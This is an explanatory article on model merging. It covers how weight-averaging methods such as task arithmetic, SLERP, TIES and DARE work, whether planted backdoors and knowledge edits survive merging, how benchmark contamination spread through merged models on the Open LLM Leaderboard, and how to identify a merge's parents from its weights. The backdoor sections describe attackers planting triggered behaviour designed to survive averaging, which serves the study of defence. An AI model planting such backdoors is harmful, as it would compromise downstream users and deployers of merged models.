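# Do backdoors and edited behaviors survive model merging?

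## What merging does to weights, and what a planted behavior is

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts. It involves no further training. Merging normally starts from a base model, a pre-trained model such as Llama 2 whose developer has released the weights publicly. Other people fine-tune it (train it a little more) on medicine or code, for example, and publish their versions. Someone else then combines a few of these versions, called component models or parents, into a merged model.

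A component can carry a planted behavior in addition to the skill its author advertises. The author may have trained it to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, or edited its weights so that it answers one particular question falsely. Whether the behavior survives a merge depends partly on how the author planted it and partly on the arithmetic of the merge.

### Why people merge

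People merge models mainly because it takes little compute, and most methods need only the models' weights, not training data. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that loads only the pieces of each model that the current step needs, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. According to the paper, people have used it for thousands of merges. Running the merged model takes no more compute than running one of its parents, whereas an ensemble (several models that all answer, with some rule for combining the answers) takes as much as all its members together.

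The skills do combine, at least in favorable cases. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, merged pairs of specialized image classifiers and kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy that the two specialists had separately. With all eight of their specialists in one model, the best merge kept 91.2%. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and a plain weighted average beat both parents on all six benchmarks they ran, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. (A more elaborate method, applied to the same pair, fell below the chat model on five of the six.)

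Anyone merging models found on the internet should probably expect less improvement. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested six merging methods on four open-weight language models, using twelve fine-tuned versions of each with overlapping or even conflicting purposes. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six, reliably produced gains.

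### Why the components must match

Merging adds and averages weights position by position, so the networks must have the same architecture, meaning the same layers, of the same sizes, in the same order. A shared architecture is not enough, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the units along with their incoming and outgoing connections doesn't change what the network computes. Similar functions therefore end up in different positions in two networks trained from different random starting weights. Averaging those networks combines unrelated weights, and the result is usually useless.

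A shared base model removes most of this problem. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain in their survey, pre-training has already assigned each unit its role, and fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from there. They also give a bound that makes the distance explicit. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the error that training reduces) and $L$ limits how quickly its slope can change, then for two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$

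$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 .$$

The closer the two models' weights are to each other, the less averaging them can lose. Some techniques reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging, but Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these were less widely adopted and less successful than merging models from a common base. Their toolkit can also stack whole layers copied from different models, which people online call frankenmerging. This involves no averaging, so the formula below doesn't cover it.

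### The merge formula

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the notion that most merging methods now rely on. A task vector $\tau_i$ is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, position by position, so it records everything that fine-tuning changed. A merge adds scaled task vectors back to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}} .$$

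The merge coefficient $\lambda_i$ multiplies component $i$'s task vector. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a study of backdoors in merged image classifiers, expresses several common methods in this form, with either one coefficient per component or a separate one for each layer.

Take an imaginary network with three weights and two components, A and B:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
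|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Component A | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Component B | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Task vector of A | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Task vector of B | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

With both coefficients at 0.5, the first merged weight is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.05, and the other two are −0.25 and 0.05. A's change of +0.4 and B's change of −0.3 to the first weight, each halved, nearly cancel, leaving it only 0.05 above its original value. Raising A's coefficient to 0.8 and lowering B's to 0.2 gives merged weights of 1.26, −0.34 and 0.02.

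Rearranging the formula gives $\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\sum_i\lambda_i)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$. When the coefficients add up to 1, the base term is zero and the merge is a weighted average of the components.

### The methods

Simple averaging sets every coefficient to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of components. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged models they had fine-tuned for the same task with different training settings. They also tried a "greedy" version that adds one model at a time and keeps it only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. Each component added to a plain average reduces the share of the others, so with ten components, each task vector is scaled to a tenth of its size.

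Task arithmetic multiplies every task vector by the same coefficient, and the coefficients don't have to add up to 1. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by testing on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues fix it at 0.3 regardless of the number of components. This matters in a large merge, because a plain average of eight components would give each a weight of 0.125.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, comes from computer animation, where Shoemake (1985), in *Animating rotation with quaternion curves*, built curves on a sphere to describe how objects and cameras turn. Applied to models, it treats the weights of two networks as two arrows, measures the angle $\Omega$ between them and moves along the arc from one to the other instead of the straight line. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), which describes a search-ranking model whose last stage of construction was a merge, has the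 formula as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)\,\theta_1+\sin(t\Omega)\,\theta_2}{\sin\Omega} ,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (all of the first model) to 1 (all of the second). There is a variant, which *SimMerge* (2026) follows, that first scales both arrows to length 1. For components with a common base the angle tends to be small, and then the shares of the two models are close to $1-t$ and $t$, so SLERP comes out close to an ordinary weighted average. In the three-weight example the angle is about 11 degrees and the halfway point is 1.055, −0.251 and 0.050, which is hardly distinguishable from the average.

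SLERP merges two models at a time, so to merge three, people merge two and then merge the result with the third. If they use the halfway point ($t = 1/2$) both times, the third model contributes about half of the final model and the first two about a quarter each. *Querit-Reranker* avoids this by lowering $t$ at each step, so three equally weighted models would use $t = 1/2$ and then $t = 1/3$.

TIES is meant to reduce cancellation like that in the first weight of the example. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) proposed three steps. The first, trim, keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. They found that keeping the top 20% worked about as well as keeping the whole vector. The second, elect a sign, adds up the remaining changes to each weight across the components and takes the sign of the total. The third, merge, averages only the changes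 with that sign, ignoring zeros, then multiplies the average by a coefficient and adds the result to the base.

Suppose that trimming keeps two of the three changes in each vector of the example. A retains 0.4 and −0.2, in weights 1 and 3, and B retains −0.3 and 0.4, in weights 1 and 2. In weight 1 the positive side wins by 0.4 to 0.3, so B's change drops out and A's goes through whole. With a coefficient of 1, which Yadav and colleagues recommend for people who have no data to tune it on, the merged weights are 1.4, −0.1 and 0.0. Each of them is exactly the value that one of the two parents had. So a large change that nobody opposes passes through TIES at full size, no matter how many other components are in the merge. (Zhang and colleagues write TIES as a sum with a coefficient of 0.3, where the original has a mean. A TIES coefficient from one paper is therefore not directly comparable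 with one from another.)

DARE ("drop and rescale") modifies task vectors before another method combines them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each weight change to zero at random with probability $p$ and multiply the rest by $1/(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.9, DARE removes nine in ten changes and makes the rest ten times as large, so the average effect on each layer's output stays the same. DARE could remove 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes with little loss of skill. This worked because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights very little, typically by less than 0.002. DARE stopped working after long continued pre-training, where the changes reached about 0.03.

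RegMean asks for more information. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, look for the merged layer whose outputs differ least, in squared distance, from what each component's own layer would have produced on that component's own data. For a linear layer with weights $W_i$ and inputs $X_i$ this has an exact solution:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \Big(\sum_i X_i^\top X_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i^\top X_i W_i .$$

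In effect, each coefficient becomes a matrix that gives a component more influence in the directions most prominent in its own data. Merging requires the matrix $X_i^\top X_i$ but not the training data, and whoever trained the component can compute and publish that matrix. The method takes a simple average of the weights outside the linear layers.

*AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns a separate coefficient for each task vector, or for each layer of each task vector. It adjusts the coefficients to minimize the entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabeled examples of the tasks. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one answer, so minimizing it makes the predictions more confident. On eight image tasks, this reached 80.1% average accuracy, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic and 72.9% for TIES, both at their best coefficient of 0.3, and 88.9%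 for a single model trained on all eight tasks together. If the unlabeled examples contain no triggers, the tuning doesn't measure how the merged model responds to one.

### Backdoors and knowledge edits

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a word, a phrase, or a small patch in an image. The model behaves normally on every other input. For example, someone might publish a road sign classifier that works well, except that it labels any sign with a particular sticker as a stop sign.

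Two numbers describe such a model, its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. If the classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 photographs of signs, none of them a stop sign and none with the sticker, its clean accuracy is 95%. If it labels 900 of the same photographs "stop sign" after the sticker is added, its attack success rate is 90%. Real stop signs are left out of the second count because the classifier would label them that way even without a backdoor. A classifier with no backdoor may also mislabel a few of the stickered photographs as stop signs, so the 90% is most informative when compared with the same count on a model without the backdoor. For a language model, someone must also decide which outputs count as what the attacker intended.

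A tester can't infer the second number from the first. Someone who downloads the road-sign model and runs a standard benchmark sees 95% and has no reason to look further.

A knowledge edit is a small, targeted change of weights that alters what a model states about a fact, for example so that it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Unlike a backdoor, it has no trigger, so anyone who asks about the capital of Australia in ordinary wording may get the false answer. The natural measure of an edit is the share of such questions that the model answers in the edited way. An edit is easier to expose than a backdoor once somebody suspects it, but a tester still has to think of that one fact, and the edit will barely change scores on general benchmarks. Edits can also be honest, as when a developer replaces an outdated fact. Ilharco and colleagues use "editing" more broadly, for any change to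 a model after pre-training.

The weights contain no label that separates either kind of planting from legitimate training. If an author fine-tunes a component on road signs and a backdoor together, the task vector holds both, and a merge coefficient of 0.3 multiplies both by 0.3. Ilharco and colleagues showed how readily unwanted behavior moves with a task vector. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on toxic comments until a classifier judged 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced that model's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

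A network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so a merging coefficient of 0.3 doesn't necessarily leave 30% of a behavior. The same scaling may also affect the skill and the backdoor quite differently. Averaging can weaken a backdoor until it no longer works, but some attackers design backdoors to survive averaging.

### One untrusted component

Zhang and colleagues describe the case that matters most to people who merge downloaded models, in which one component comes from an attacker and the rest from honest authors. The attacker may upload the component to a public platform with good results on its advertised task, and somebody picks it for those results. Or several companies may agree to pool their fine-tuned models, and one has tampered with its contribution.

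After the attacker publishes the component, the person merging chooses the other components, the method and the coefficients, and the attacker may not know any of these in advance. This puts the attacker in a weaker position than in the classic setting, where the victim deploys the backdoored model exactly as the attacker made it. The person merging is honest but can judge the component only by its weights and its author's description.

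A backdoor can affect tasks other than the attacker's own. In one attack by Zhang and colleagues, the tampered component was a classifier for everyday objects, while another author had supplied the road-sign component. The backdoor made the merged model read other signs, such as a 120 km/h speed limit, as stop signs. Inspecting only the road-sign component would not have revealed the backdoor. The tampered model may also be an earlier ancestor rather than a direct parent, because Arcee's *mergekit* can chain merges, using the output of one as a component of the next.

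## How merged models on a public leaderboard lost track of their ancestors

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of open-weight language models run by Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public repository of such models. By late 2023, merged models filled many of its top ranks, and several of them descended from models trained on some of the leaderboard's test questions. Most of the people who merged and used them didn't know this. Volunteers traced the ancestry by hand from one model page to the next, but some of the pages had already disappeared.

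Hugging Face started the leaderboard because published scores were hard to compare. It wrote in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that developers often reported scores without reproducible code, or with whatever prompts suited their own model best. The leaderboard put the same questions to every model in the same order. According to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, it launched in summer 2023 and quickly became the standard reference for open models. By the end of that year it averaged scores on six benchmarks whose questions were all public: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

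Anyone could submit a model, and many people submitted versions of Mistral 7B, a base model with about seven billion weights. In *Brainstorming*, a discussion of how to repair the ranking, one user compared Mistral 7B's score on each benchmark with the best score from any of its fine-tuned versions. The gain was 35.3 points on GSM8K and 30.6 on TruthfulQA, but only 4.2 on Winogrande and 1.1 on MMLU. The concentration of gains in two tests was suspicious, but a large gain doesn't prove anything improper, because fine-tuning can teach a model to do arithmetic.

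### Test questions in the training data

Contamination here means that a model's training data included some of the questions later used to test it. Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's lead maintainer, compared a contaminated model to a pupil who has memorized the answers to one maths test. In *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)* she added that reworded test questions count too. Contamination is often accidental, because fine-tuning datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of examples and few people check them all against the benchmarks.

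Two popular datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, contained TruthfulQA prompts, as the discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* pointed out in late 2023. A user called HDiffusion checked the leaderboard's top 20 and listed ten models as having used either dataset, directly or through a parent. Two were later removed from the list because one had used a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback and the other was a fine-tuned version of that model.

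Most of the remaining eight led back to a single model, LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, whose author had trained it on Nectar. The merged model trinity-v1 contained LeoScorpius. Someone built go-bruins-v2.1.1 on trinity-v1, and someone else used go-bruins-v2.1.1 in GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B, which was then three steps removed from LeoScorpius. The model pages for two other entries no longer existed, so HDiffusion could only say what those models had probably contained.

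So far, the contamination had only been inferred from the models' ancestry. SaylorTwift, who led Hugging Face's work on contamination, then ran an unfinished detection tool on the suspect models and reported that they were contaminated, at least on TruthfulQA. This is the most direct evidence in the case that the effects of training on test questions persisted in the descendants. It doesn't show how much of the effect each merge preserved, because people had also fine-tuned some of these models after merging them, occasionally on more contaminated data.

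Hugging Face flagged the models and began hiding flagged models by default. A flag affected only the ranking, so people could still download a flagged model and merge it again.

The contaminated models weren't necessarily bad. One user found go-bruins-v2.1.1 the best model he had tried for fantasy role-play, and another praised its grasp of humor. Phil337, a frequent commenter, also liked it, but thought its score of about 75 should have been closer to 66. He based that estimate on his own test questions, which nobody else could inspect.

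He also said that merging had become so easy that people took the highest-scoring models, which were often the contaminated ones, and merged them to gain a fraction of a point. Others then merged the results, and by his account some models on the leaderboard combined eight or more others.

### Marcoroni-7B-v3 and its descendants

A group that published as AIDC-ai-business made Marcoroni-7B-v3 by fine-tuning a merged model, MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. The group used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Marcoroni-7B-v3 scored about five points higher than its parent on TruthfulQA.

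In *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, a user asked Hugging Face to flag the model, saying its makers had explained little and had changed its description. Fourrier replied that Hugging Face didn't flag models without more proof. The makers then named their three sources of training data, including Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback, and said they had removed possible duplicates. Phil337 argued that more DPO could hardly raise an already heavily DPO-trained model's TruthfulQA score by five points unless the data contained the test.

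The makers' account also shows that a model's name doesn't identify one fixed set of weights. Their first upload was faulty, so they replaced the weights under the same name. In *Please delete the submission*, one of the makers, xxyyy123, asked Hugging Face to withdraw the faulty version's score.

Anyone who had merged the model before the replacement was working with different weights from anyone who merged it afterwards.

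AIDC-ai-business later removed the model from Hugging Face. A maintainer marked its results "deleted" and closed the request without ruling on contamination. The suspicion is strong, given the training data and the jump in score, but Hugging Face never published a test result for this model.

In early 2024, rishiraj complained in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* that the model had vanished without being flagged, while models derived from it still filled the leaderboard. Fourrier answered that Hugging Face usually didn't flag deleted models because they no longer appeared in the ranking. That practice was reasonable for keeping the ranking tidy, but a flag would also have warned people who were using the derived models.

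Another participant in the same discussion traced one line of descent to Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B, two of the best-known small models of the time. The table lists the links participants reported.

| Model | Reported ancestry |
|---|---|
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | A merge that included una-cybertron-7b-v2 |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, after DPO |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | A merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14 |
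| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Marcoro14-7B-slerp |
| Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B | distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp, among others |

Even this reconstruction is incomplete, because it traces only one parent of the Marcoro14 merge. The other parent, version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Merge-14, was also a merge. The later version 0.2 contained trinity-v1, which contained LeoScorpius, and one of Marcoroni's makers said that LeoScorpius had started as a merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 with Marcoroni's own parent. If version 0.1 had a similar ancestry, Marcoroni was an ancestor on both sides of the Marcoro14 merge, and mixing in the second parent would have diluted its influence less than you would expect from the recipe.

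Maxime Labonne, who made the Beagle models and had written widely used course material on language models, agreed that Hugging Face should flag all of them, including his own. He wrote that he was embarrassed to have unknowingly spread contaminated models, and he was rebuilding his merges from cleaner parent models. He didn't want Hugging Face to delete the old ones because they seemed to work better than the uncontaminated alternatives.

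HDiffusion urged more caution. Hugging Face had flagged version 3 of una-cybertron but not version 2, which was in Marcoroni's ancestry, so rishiraj corrected the original post. A shared name or dataset was a reason to test a model, but not proof that it was contaminated.

### Turdus and its descendants

Turdus is known to be contaminated because its author announced it. In *udkai_Turdus*, Hromada (2024) described an experiment in which he trained an existing model, NeuralMarcoro14-7B, on about 1,200 modified Winogrande prompts. Turdus went through these prompts once and an earlier model, Garrulus, went through them twice, and Hromada called Turdus the "less contaminated" of the two.

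He wanted to know what training on one benchmark does to scores on the others:

| Benchmark | NeuralMarcoro14-7B | Turdus |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 |
| Average of the five | 72.05 | 72.25 |

Three scores rose and two fell, and the average rose by only 0.2 points. With only one training run, a difference that small could easily be noise, though the rise of almost two points on ARC is harder to dismiss. When Hromada asked whether such side effects counted as contamination, Fourrier said no. She regarded a higher test score from training on unrelated data as an interesting case of one skill helping another. Training on Winogrande itself did count as contamination, and Hugging Face flagged Garrulus.

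Hromada's openness did little to stop the spread. While users were still discussing the flag for Garrulus, one reported that somebody had already used Garrulus in a merge and that the new model's owner didn't know about the problem. Soon afterwards, MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed further descendants. Garrulus had been merged into NexoNimbus-7B, which had then been merged into test2_3. Another account had published successive merges containing Turdus. MichaelKarpe thought that every seven-billion-parameter model then ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B was contaminated. Hugging Face flagged the models on his list.

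The two family trees were also connected. In *Flagging models with incorrect tags*, adamo1139 traced Turdus through NeuralMarcoro14-7B to the merge that contained Marcoroni-7B-v3. So Turdus, whose author had declared one contamination, had probably inherited another that he didn't mention. Readers of the Turdus page could learn about the Winogrande prompts and the name of the parent, but they had to look up the parent's ancestors to find the rest.

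UDK dot AI, the group that published Turdus and Garrulus, still listed both models for download on its page in July 2026, after the dispute had ended.

### How contamination differs from a backdoor

Contamination differs from a backdoor in that it has no trigger, and anyone who runs the benchmark sees its effect, although they may mistake it for skill. It also raises the scores people use to choose which models to merge. Each time someone picked two models from the top of the ranking, they were more likely to pick contaminated ones, which helped the contamination spread. A backdoor that leaves benchmark scores unchanged would spread only to the extent that people merged the model for its other qualities.

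We also can't infer how long a backdoor would last from the survival of contamination over several generations. Some of the merged models had parents that were related to each other, and several were trained further on contaminated data after the merge. A backdoor planted in one parent, unrelated to the others, would have neither advantage.

People adopted high-scoring models almost at once and merged them, others adopted those merges, and few looked further back than the direct parents. If Marcoroni-7B-v3 had carried a backdoor, it would have spread through the same merges as the contamination. The contamination test wouldn't have found it, because that test measures familiarity with benchmark questions and never presents a trigger.

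Nobody in these discussions reported a malicious backdoor, but they weren't looking for one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the models had none.

### Missing, wrong and deleted records

On Hugging Face, a model's author describes it on a model card, a page of free text with some structured fields at the top. In late 2023 one of those fields could name a base model, but Hugging Face was still working on a good way to record the several parents of a merge. Users then asked for at least a way to tell merged models from other models. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 complained that people spent great effort on fine-tuning a model, only for someone to merge it with others and take the top rank.

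Hugging Face declined to make a separate leaderboard but introduced a "merge" tag. Authors were supposed to add it themselves, and Fourrier acknowledged that this depended on their good faith. Several users predicted that the tag wouldn't be enough, since many uploaders barely wrote a model card.

Adamo1139, a volunteer, listed 13 models that lacked the merge tag although they were merges or descended from merges. One of them, neuronovo-7B-v0.3, was fine-tuned from version 0.2, which derived from MistralTrix-v1, which derived from GML-Mistral-merged-v1, a merge of two models that, according to another user, Hugging Face had already flagged. A user had to follow four links to find that out. Another model's ancestry could not be fully traced, because the card of its merged parent named only two of the models that had gone into it.

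While correcting the tags, Hugging Face also wrongly flagged several models as untagged merges, including SUS-Chat-34B, which its developers had fine-tuned directly from a base model. At that point the maintainers had no function for removing a mistaken flag.

Some cards contained nothing useful. Adamo1139 pointed to one account whose models all had the same default text, and to another whose owner called the training method proprietary and declined to answer questions. He suspected that people had started to withhold details because disclosing them could get a model flagged, which would mean that enforcement had made the records worse. Hugging Face required a card of a minimum length, but it had no good way to check whether the contents were true or complete.

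Other cards may have been false. In *Ethical Issues*, a user accused AIDC-ai-business of presenting earlier Marcoroni models as fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 when they came from other people's fine-tuned models. In *AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-70B is weird*, AIdinner noticed that the configuration file of the 70-billion-weight version contained the name of a different model, sheep-duck-llama-2. A leftover name in a configuration file is a good clue to a model's origin, but the model's author can easily remove it.

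Deleted parent models were the hardest obstacle to tracing a merge's ancestry. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that hiding merges by default made them look disreputable. Fourrier explained that people know the base model and fine-tuning data of an ordinary fine-tuned model, but that it had become almost impossible to get a clear view of merges because there were now "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". She had also observed that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, good benchmark results often failed to carry over to actual use.

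In the same discussion, Phil337 suggested that this may happen because every model contains a little contamination and merging adds these small amounts together. He made clear that he was guessing, and nobody there tested the idea. Repeatedly choosing the highest scorers would also make scores rise faster than real ability, even if merging itself added nothing.

The shortage of records also made testing harder. The detection method compared a suspect with a reference model, so a tester had to know something about the suspect's ancestry before starting. Testing every model on the leaderboard would also have required detailed outputs that Hugging Face hadn't saved, and regenerating them would have taken a lot of computing. The company therefore relied on users to report suspects and kept the list of flagged models by hand. Habib's *flag model*, for example, is a change to the leaderboard's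 code that adds an entry to this list, where each name has a link to the discussion that justified it.

### Merging without anyone choosing the parents

Labonne also built the automerger, a program that merged models without human choice. According to kosti's *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, it picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them using either SLERP (40% probability) or a combination of DARE and TIES (60% probability). Each method always used the same settings.

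Merging randomly selected models from a contaminated pool spreads contamination quickly. Suppose that eight of the top 20 models are contaminated. The chance that both members of a random pair are clean is 12/20 × 11/19, or about 35%, so about 65% of the merges would have at least one contaminated parent. If such a merge scored well and somebody submitted it, it could enter the top 20 and become a parent itself. The same arithmetic applies to backdoors, but if only one of the 20 models had a backdoor, one merge in ten would include that model.

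Kosti collected data on 110 of the program's merges, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE and TIES. The program chose parents at random, but some appeared much more often than others. Counting only the parent listed as the "base model" in each merge recipe, five models accounted for 47 of the 110 merges. The most common, StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, accounted for 14 and, judging by its name, was itself a SLERP merge. A problem in that model could have reached 14 new models without anyone choosing it as a parent.

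The automerger recorded the settings for each merge, so Kosti could retrieve them and identify the direct parents. But these records are of limited use when the parents' own histories are incomplete.

### After the leaderboard

Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard with a harder version in 2024, but the old problem continued. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit reported that people were submitting models as "not merged" even though the models' own descriptions listed them as merges, and gave a 32-billion-parameter model as an example. Hugging Face offered to flag any models that users reported.

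The leaderboard closed in March 2025. In a post on 14 March, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several rankings run by others, arguing that sharing the work was healthier than relying on one company. burtenshaw didn't explain in the post why Hugging Face closed the leaderboard, so the post isn't evidence that the contamination disputes were the cause. The first version's results remain in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which holds about 7,000 datasets.

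A few months later, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. By that time the site's structured fields could record a merge and list more than one parent. The study used these fields to build family trees, linking each model to the parents its author had declared.

Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of derived models, such as fine-tuned models and compressed copies. Most recorded lineages were short. For fine-tuning alone, the researchers counted 191,072 links between a parent and a child, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. A few families reached nearly 40 generations. When measuring depth, the researchers followed only the first parent listed for each merged model, so some lineages may be longer than these figures suggest.

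About 67% of all models had a model card, and models with recorded relatives almost always had one. But a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and around 30% of derived models had cards whose wording indicated that they were generated automatically. Someone who reads only the card of the newest model in a long line is therefore likely to see one of the least informative cards in the family.

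License information also changed, though it should be simple to copy. The child had a different license from its parent in 15% of the parent-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues could compare. The changes tended to be toward looser terms, and some may have violated the original license.

All of these figures depend on links that authors chose to declare. A merged model whose author declares none appears in the data to have no ancestors. Anyone who needs to know where it came from has to examine the weights, which can retain measurable traces of its parents.

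## Identifying a merged model's parents from its weights

When a model card omits the parents or names the wrong ones, as many did on the leaderboard, it may still be possible to identify them from the weights. Most merging methods add scaled copies of the parents' task vectors to the base model, so someone who has the base model and a list of possible parents can often work out which ones were merged and in what proportions. The software for this is new, has had little testing, and can't identify a parent that isn't on the list.

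Software that identifies a model's parents from its weights would be useful because many model cards don't name them. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined about 800,000 models on Hugging Face and estimated that fewer than 165,000 had a card naming the direct parent. Many other cards named only the original base model.

### Why similarity scores aren't enough

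The obvious approach is to compare the merged model with each suspected parent. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as one long vector and equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989 between a merged model and its three known parents. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) used its own measure on a merge of the same three parents, and all three again scored high.

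The scores correctly show that the models are related, but not much more. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that all models from one base score as nearly identical. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and one of its fine-tuned versions. A model from the same base that wasn't part of the merge could therefore score about as high as a real parent. The scores also don't measure how much each parent contributed.

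### Solving for the shares

Subtracting the base model removes what all these models have in common. What remains is the merged model's task vector, which for two parents is approximately

$$\tau_{\text{merged}} \approx \lambda_A \tau_A + \lambda_B \tau_B .$$

Anyone with the weights of all four models knows everything here except the two coefficients. Each weight supplies one equation, so a merge of two large models gives billions of equations for two unknowns. Three weights are enough to show the method:

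| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of parent A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Task vector of parent B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Task vector of the merged model | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Only A changed the first weight, so A's share must be 0.7. Only B changed the second, so twice B's share is 0.6, and B's share is 0.3. We can check these shares on the third weight, where 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, which matches the change in the merged model. If A and B were the wrong parents, the third equation would probably fail.

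Real merges rarely fit exactly, partly because software rounds the weights when it saves them. If the third merged value were 1.9, no pair of shares would satisfy all three equations. The least squares method finds the pair with the smallest total squared error, which here is about 0.78 and 0.31.

The procedure works well only if the parents' task vectors point in different directions, and they usually do. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 176 language models from 16 families, each family descended from one base model. The cosine similarity between two models' task vectors averaged 0.023. A and B in the example have a similarity of 0.4, so real parents are usually easier to separate.

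The formula fits some merge methods better than others. It is exact for simple averaging and task arithmetic, and very close for SLERP when the parents share a base. DARE adds random noise but preserves the shares on average. The formula fits RegMean less well because RegMean's coefficients are matrices rather than single numbers.

TIES can distort the shares because it discards small changes and changes with the losing sign. In the earlier three-weight TIES example, the parents' task vectors were (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and (−0.3, 0.4, −0.1), and the merged task vector was (0.4, 0.4, −0.2). Least squares gives shares of 1.29 and 0.53, although TIES weighted both parents equally. Such errors may average out over the far larger number of weights in a real model, but this is not guaranteed.

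### An early test on image models

Horwitz and colleagues mainly wanted to reconstruct family trees in which every model has one parent, but they also ran a small experiment on merges. They took three pre-trained image models, named ImageNet, MAE and DINO after the data or method used to train them, and averaged each pair. Then they fine-tuned five models from each original and each merge, 30 in all.

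To find a merged model's parents, they compared its weights with the average weights of each original's five descendants. The two true parents always had the highest similarity:

| Models averaged | Similarity to the first | Similarity to the second | Similarity to the model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and DINO | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet and MAE | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| DINO and MAE | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

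This identified every parent correctly, even though the merged models had undergone further training. But the test was easy because the three originals came from separate pre-training runs, so a model that wasn't a parent scored almost exactly zero. People normally merge language models that share a base, and in that case every candidate scores close to 1. The similarity scores also didn't match the parents' shares of the merge, which were half each, probably because some of the originals had larger weights overall and dominated the average. Horwitz and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and left a full method for merges to later work.

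### Finding the base model

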